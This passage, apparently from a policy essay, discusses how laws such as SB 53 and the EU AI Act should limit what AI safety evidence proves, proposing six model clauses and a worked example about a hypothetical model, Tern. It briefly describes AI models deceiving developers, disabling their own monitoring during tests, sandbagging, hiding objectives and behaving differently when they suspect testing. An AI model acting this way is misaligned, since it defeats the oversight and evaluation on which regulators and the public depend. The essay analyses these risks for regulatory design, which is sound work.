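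Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case also specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The EU code requires something similar in the Model Report, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released. Regulators in the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, by contrast, must approve a safety case before they license a facility. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had worked more closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected its case early and asked for the missing information. Because they were outsiders commenting on a published paper, they had to fill in many of the gaps themselves.

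A reviewer with the power to reject a safety case also needs a clearly defined role. QinetiQ was nominally independent, but it never clarified its role. The MOD's procedure for safety cases, *SMP12* (2007), distinguishes between agreeing, endorsing and authorising a report. Such distinctions are useful if each signature certifies that the signer has done something specific, such as reading the evidence or accepting the remaining risk.

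Regulators would also need enough skilled staff. One round of comments on one argument about one model took four person-months, and a company eager to release its next model will want a faster answer. Buhl and colleagues warn that because review depends on judgment, poor cases may sometimes pass and regulators may do companies undue favours. Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives some protection, because a reviewer who runs out of time must then withhold approval.

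## Drafting clauses that limit what evidence proves

A safety case sets out a developer's argument, but legislators still have to decide how much legal weight its evidence carries. Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws state what behavioural tests, documentation and red-teaming can establish, and require different evidence for absence claims than for claims that tests can settle, such as a claim that bias stays within a limit. They also want the evaluators who already get voluntary access to unreleased models to collect evidence from inside those models.

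### A survey of 21 instruments

These proposals rest on Seth and Sankarapu's survey of 21 instruments, 17 that they count as new since 2019 and four others for comparison. For each one, they asked what evidence it accepts and how much access to the model an outsider would need to check the resulting claims. They then compared that level of access with what evaluators such as AISI routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They coded an instrument green if outsiders could routinely check its claims, amber if they could check them only partly or with special arrangements, and red if they would need access that independent verifiers don't have at scale.

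Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, received even a partial green rating, because its claims are mostly limited to what tests can support. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 received red ratings, and nearly everything else received amber.

Seth and Sankarapu blame the mismatch on three pressures: companies want to release models quickly, countries want to keep up with their rivals, and output tests are easier to run than anything deeper. They expect later laws to copy an accepted proxy, but the evidence from American state laws is mixed. New York moved towards California's disclosure rules, but California removed the presumption from SB 813, and Colorado repealed its own presumption before it took effect.

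The coding is less solid than the table suggests. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against primary texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, since it depends on what access outsiders ought to have. When they changed the codes of five debatable rows, their main conclusion did not change. That was bound to happen, because they hold that current access can't settle absence claims and they read nearly every instrument as containing some. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the instruments really contain such claims.

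*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law. Just two of those six impose evaluation on the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act. Self-assessment was the most common arrangement. These findings give some support to the view that outsiders verify little, and they mean that most of these legislatures have yet to write binding provisions on evaluation.

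### What SB 53 asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats a model's evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so a large developer has to describe how it assesses that risk. The Act doesn't require the developer to prove that the risk is absent or to show that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu code SB 53 red because they think it does require developers to rule out hidden objectives, even though it is one of the four rows they checked.

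Seth and Sankarapu also write, incorrectly, that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047. SB 53 has civil penalties, which only the attorney general can recover under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

Misreading SB 53 as a demand for proof that a model has no hidden objectives could lead lawmakers to the wrong remedy. A law that demanded such proof would have to demand less or wait for better science. SB 53 demands a description, and people may mistake that description for proof. A clause stating what the description shows would help prevent this.

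Another gap in SB 53 is that a model's deception of its developer counts as a reportable incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model disables its own monitoring during such a test, the developer may have to include the result in its next summary but does not have to report it as an incident within 15 days.

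### Thresholds for evidence from inside a model

Seth and Sankarapu specify a pilot for their third proposal. A developer would make a claim that a verifier can test, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It would support the claim with three kinds of internal evidence. A linear probe would predict from the model's activations whether a prompt triggers the behaviour. Activation patching, which replaces activations in one part of the model to see what changes, would identify the parts that refusals depend on. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show whether the mechanism arose during that training.

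The verifier would repeat all this inside a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret, and publish the result whether or not it reproduced the developer's findings. An independent body would set the minimum scores. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning that, given one random example of each kind, it ranks them correctly at least 95 percent of the time. Disabling the identified parts would have to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison would have to show a positive difference.

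Seth and Sankarapu admit that these scores could become a new proxy for safety. A developer could train its model to produce a clean probe result that has little to do with why the model refuses. They reply that three kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask for.

That reply is reasonable, but a more basic limitation is that the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can check against known examples. An undiscovered objective has no known examples. The pilot could therefore strengthen a claim about refusals without settling the absence claims that motivated it. The 0.95 threshold also draws on the earlier probe experiment, so it shares that experiment's weaknesses.

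Model size is another obstacle. Parts of the pilot are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for frontier models with more than 405 billion. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could submit a machine-readable certificate with these scores under Article 55, after a 72-hour audit. An official could easily just check off such a certificate, so the law would need to specify which questions the certificate leaves open.

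### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose instead to regulate the reasoning that connects a test to a conclusion. Developers would publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. An evaluation of an existing model rests on at least three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models require more assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for somebody to catch them.

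Some of these assumptions may be justifiable when the threat is a human attacker. Evaluators can use a version of the model without safety training and train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If skilled evaluators fail with that advantage, attackers will probably fail without it. This reasoning doesn't work for a model that acts on its own, because it might find routes no human would notice or underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming that evaluators have elicited such a model's full capabilities.

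"Declare and Justify" concludes that unless developers justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. It would also require development to stop if the justifications were inadequate. Since the paper argues that several of the assumptions can't currently be justified, this rule would probably have stopped much frontier development when it was proposed.

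Developers can fairly object that no available evidence would satisfy such a rule. That is a good argument against using an evidence rule to halt development, because legislators who want a halt should enact one openly. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to declare their assumptions, because if an assumption fails, the law can restrict what the developer may claim or how people may use the model.

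*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes this kind of restriction for AI that judges people. An employer with software that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job could not use the prediction as evidence that an applicant lacks diligence. If the evidence doesn't support a claim, the employer would have to narrow its use of the software, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions the claim affected.

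When two explanations fit the same observations, Mukundan and colleagues also say the regulator should ask whether the proposed action would be justified whichever explanation is true, since more observations of the same kind wouldn't reveal which one is. Letting a model summarise public documents might be acceptable even if the model had a hidden objective, but letting it run a power station would not be.

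### Grades of assurance

Accountants already have terms for different degrees of confidence. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' reproduction of the international standard, distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything suggested a material error. The report must state that this assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or, where the law allows, withdraw.

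*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, gives "nothing came to our attention" as the typical wording of a limited assurance conclusion. That wording suits a red-team campaign that found nothing. But ICAEW warns that limited assurance covers a wide range of comfort, so readers can tell little from the phrase about how thorough the testing was.

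Limited assurance may also be too little when a wrong conclusion would have grave consequences. The Australian guidance in AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* notes that the consequences can be so great that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to users. A hidden objective in a powerful model is plausibly such a case, but nobody can yet give reasonable assurance that a model has none. An auditor who followed this guidance would therefore have to decline to give a conclusion.

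Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, adapt the idea to AI companies with four assurance levels.

| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months of testing, with limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to elicit, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months of testing, interviews and repeats of some company tests | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
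| 3 | Several years of monitoring with full access | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and logs, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A January 2026 paper on AI auditing recommends the first of its audit levels for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the top two as not yet feasible. Its sample conclusion for the first level reads, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence" of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Because the sentence includes the duration and type of access, a marketing department would find it harder to quote the result without its limits. Audit findings would also lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance if the company connects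 the model to a new tool.

The levels mostly measure how well an audit guards against a company deceiving its auditors. But a company could keep perfect logs and be entirely honest, yet still misunderstand its model's objectives. Auditors at the second level would look for sandbagging, but Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the doubts that remain even at the third. An audit report should therefore give separate conclusions about the company's records and about the model's behaviour.

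### Six model clauses

The clauses in italics below are drafts, and "the Authority" means whichever regulator a legislature chooses. The first clause requires a stated claim and evidence that matches it.

> *Before releasing a covered model, the developer shall state each safety claim on which it relies, the conditions under which the claim holds, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect them. Before running a test, the developer shall fix the scoring rule and the result that would defeat the claim. If the Authority finds an assumption unjustified, the developer may rely only on a narrower claim that does not need it.*

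This would expose missing evidence as well as weak evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A developer claiming that its model lacks those abilities could not satisfy the clause with a long list of benchmark scores.

The scoring rule matters because, as Kaur points out, a harm rate depends on how answers are graded as well as on the model. A strict grader who counts borderline answers as harmful will report a higher rate than a lenient one from the same transcripts. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) shows how to set the rule early. In its plan for testing a legal research assistant, two lawyers independently list the authorities each memo needs before the software writes anything, and record their disagreements.

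The second clause prevents anyone from treating completed work as proof.

> *Tests, risk records and outside reports are relevant to whether a model is safe, but they create no presumption that it is. The developer has the burden of establishing each claim on which it relies. Compliance with this Act does not prevent the Authority from acting on a danger.*

The first sentence resembles the audit clause in California's SB 813, and the last follows Article 82 of the EU's AI Act. A legislature that wants to avoid the result in *Riegel* should add a sentence saying that permission to release a model does not bar claims for injury.

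Companies may object that courts need certainty, and they would lose a presumption of conformity that they can plan around. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes that presumption as effectively a safe harbour. But the Authority can still give companies a definite decision when the evidence is uncertain. For example, it can grant a developer the right to sell a model for six months without finding that the model is safe. Teichmann notes that the AI Act doesn't equate compliance with zero risk and requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable. A law could also keep presumptions for facts that documents prove well, such as who approved a release.

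A claim limit comes third, on the model of the British nuclear regulator's.

> *A developer shall not claim a harm rate lower than the 95 percent upper bound that its tests support, after allowing for trials that resemble each other. Nor shall it claim a rate lower than the limit the Authority has set for that kind of evidence. A behavioural evaluation does not by itself establish that a model lacks a property it could conceal.*

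A number in a statute can mislead more than most numbers because it looks official. A reader might take "1 in 1,000" for a measured danger to the public when it describes answers to a set of test prompts. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* proposes a 3 percent tolerance and a 95 percent confidence level for its legal assistant, but doesn't offer either as a general legal standard. These are good reasons to publish each number with the population it describes. Using a phrase such as "low risk" instead would hide the same uncertainty, and nobody could check the claim.

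The fourth clause makes developers state the limits of a result.

> *Whenever a developer publishes a safety result or relies on one, it shall state next to the result what the testers did, for how long and with what access. It shall also name the most serious harm that the result does not rule out.*

People often don't read disclaimers, and American doctors' poor understanding of device clearance suggests that standard legal wording teaches people little. The clause therefore puts the limit beside the result, where readers are more likely to see it. Judges, insurers and hospital purchasing departments do read such statements, and the FDA's disclaimer helped Lora Lohr in court. But no important protection should depend on a customer reading anything, so the other clauses bind the developer and the Authority directly.

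Provisional permission with an expiry date comes fifth, adapted from accelerated approval of drugs.

> *Permission to release a model lasts for six months and covers only the uses, forms of access and safeguards that it names. It ends earlier if a stated assumption proves false or the developer materially changes the model or its safeguards. The developer shall at all times be able to withdraw the model.*

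Makena stayed on sale while its manufacturer disputed the evidence. Under this clause, permission would end unless the Authority renewed it, so delay would hurt the developer. The clause's last sentence would in effect prohibit companies from publishing the weights of covered models, which is a serious drawback. Legislators should debate that openly instead of leaving developers to discover it.

The last clause bans overstatement, as the FDA's misbranding rule and SB 53 already do in narrower ways.

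> *In promoting or supplying a model, no person shall state or imply that a test, record, report or permission establishes more than the Authority has accepted that it establishes.*

Some companies test for the publicity, so a developer that can't advertise a clean result, and gains no presumption from one, may test less. The law should therefore require a minimum set of tests and reward better evidence with wider or longer permission. It could also protect a developer from penalties for faults its own testers find, if it reports and fixes them. Texas's red-teaming defence, read literally, doesn't require the developer to fix the fault. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practices.

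### One submission under the clauses

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Tern, which it claims is "safe against biological misuse". The company submits a complete risk file, one report from an outside red team, and test results for 2,000 prompts about biological weapons, none of which produced a harmful answer. The red team ran twelve campaigns over five weeks, and all of the campaigns failed.

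The Authority would reject that claim under the first clause because it doesn't state which harm the company has ruled out, for which users or under which safeguards. The company then calculates a harm rate below 0.15 percent, but its 2,000 prompts are 20 versions each of 100 templates. If results for versions of the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts are equivalent to about 690 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 0.43 percent.

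| Evidence | What the company may say | What it may not say |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 clean prompts | "We are 95 percent confident that Tern answers fewer than 1 in 230 prompts like these harmfully. Attackers may use different ones." | "Tern refuses to help with biological weapons." |
| Complete risk file | "We followed our risk procedure, and the file records who approved the release. It does not show how Tern behaves." | "Our risk management proves that Tern is safe." |
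| Red-team report | "In twelve campaigns over five weeks, outside testers obtained no dangerous help. More skilled attackers might." | "Independent experts confirmed that Tern cannot help an attacker." |
| All three together | "We found no sign of dangerous help. We have not ruled out a hidden objective." | "Tern has passed every safety check." |

The company might respond by running 5 million prompts of the same sort. If all were clean and counted as independent, the formula would give an upper bound of about 1 in 1.7 million. But if the Authority has set a limit of 1 in 1,000 for tests of this kind, the company could still claim no better than that, because more prompts like these reveal little about what attackers will try.

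Even if the twelve campaigns in the red-team report were independent, the same team might succeed in up to 22 percent of further attempts. The report also has no positive control, so the Authority can't tell whether these testers would recognise a dangerous model. The Authority asks them to repeat the campaigns on a version of Tern without its refusal training, and they obtain dangerous help in eleven of the twelve.

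That result helps the company by showing that the testers are competent and that the safeguards stopped them. But it also shows that Tern has the dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that its model is incapable. Its case now depends entirely on the safeguards, which anyone with a copy of the weights could try to remove.

The Authority may refuse permission, or it may let the company offer Tern for six months through its own servers to customers whose identities it has checked, with a separate filter on answers about pathogens. The Authority has to weigh the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the harm of withholding a useful one, and publish the reasons for its choice. It may treat the risk file as evidence that the company is well run, but it may not use the file's completeness as a reason to record Tern as safe.

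None of the three pieces of evidence reveals much about whether Tern has a hidden objective. The Authority should record this and then ask, as Mukundan and colleagues would, whether the permitted use would be acceptable if Tern had one. Answering students' questions might be acceptable, but operating equipment in a virology laboratory would not be, so the permission should exclude it.

Suppose three months later an employee leaks logs in which Tern often suspected it was being tested. If the company had listed as an assumption that Tern behaves normally when tested, and the Authority finds that the logs disprove that assumption, the permission ends. The company can't keep the permission by citing the passed tests, because passing them created no presumption. It can apply again with better evidence.

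### Who should update the rules

Legislators are badly placed to keep technical rules current. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that prescriptive rules on evaluation quickly become obsolete. The phrase "state of the art" in Article 55 lets the duty grow stricter as methods improve, without a new Act. But Teichmann points out that the phrase doesn't settle who decides what the state of the art is, and expects standards bodies to settle much of that question.

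The legislature should keep the rules that don't depend on technology, including the burden of proof, the absence of a presumption and the ban on overstatement. It should also decide who may judge a risk of catastrophe acceptable.

Claim limits and the length of permissions need more frequent changes, so a public agency should set them. It should be able to tighten a limit quickly when researchers discover a weakness in a test. Before relaxing a limit, it should have to publish evidence that results of that kind have predicted how models behave in use. Relaxing should be harder because a limit that is too generous could do far more harm than one that is briefly too strict, though companies would complain that this is lopsided.

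Standards bodies know most about methods, such as how to correct for similar prompts or run a positive control. But they can be slow, as they were with EN 18286, and companies that will use a standard often help to write it. The agency should therefore have to approve each method and be able to exclude weak parts, as the European Commission did with optional passwords. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The body could strike off bad auditors, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Such a body might attract specialists a ministry couldn't hire, though officials without expertise of their own could approve whatever the specialists sent them.

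Each claim limit should also expire after two years unless the agency renews it and gives its reasons, so that nobody keeps relying on an old proxy just because it is already in the rules. The law should specify that if the agency misses the date, developers may report only what their testers observed, without claiming any harm rate, until the agency acts. If developers could instead claim whatever they liked, they would gain from delaying the renewal.
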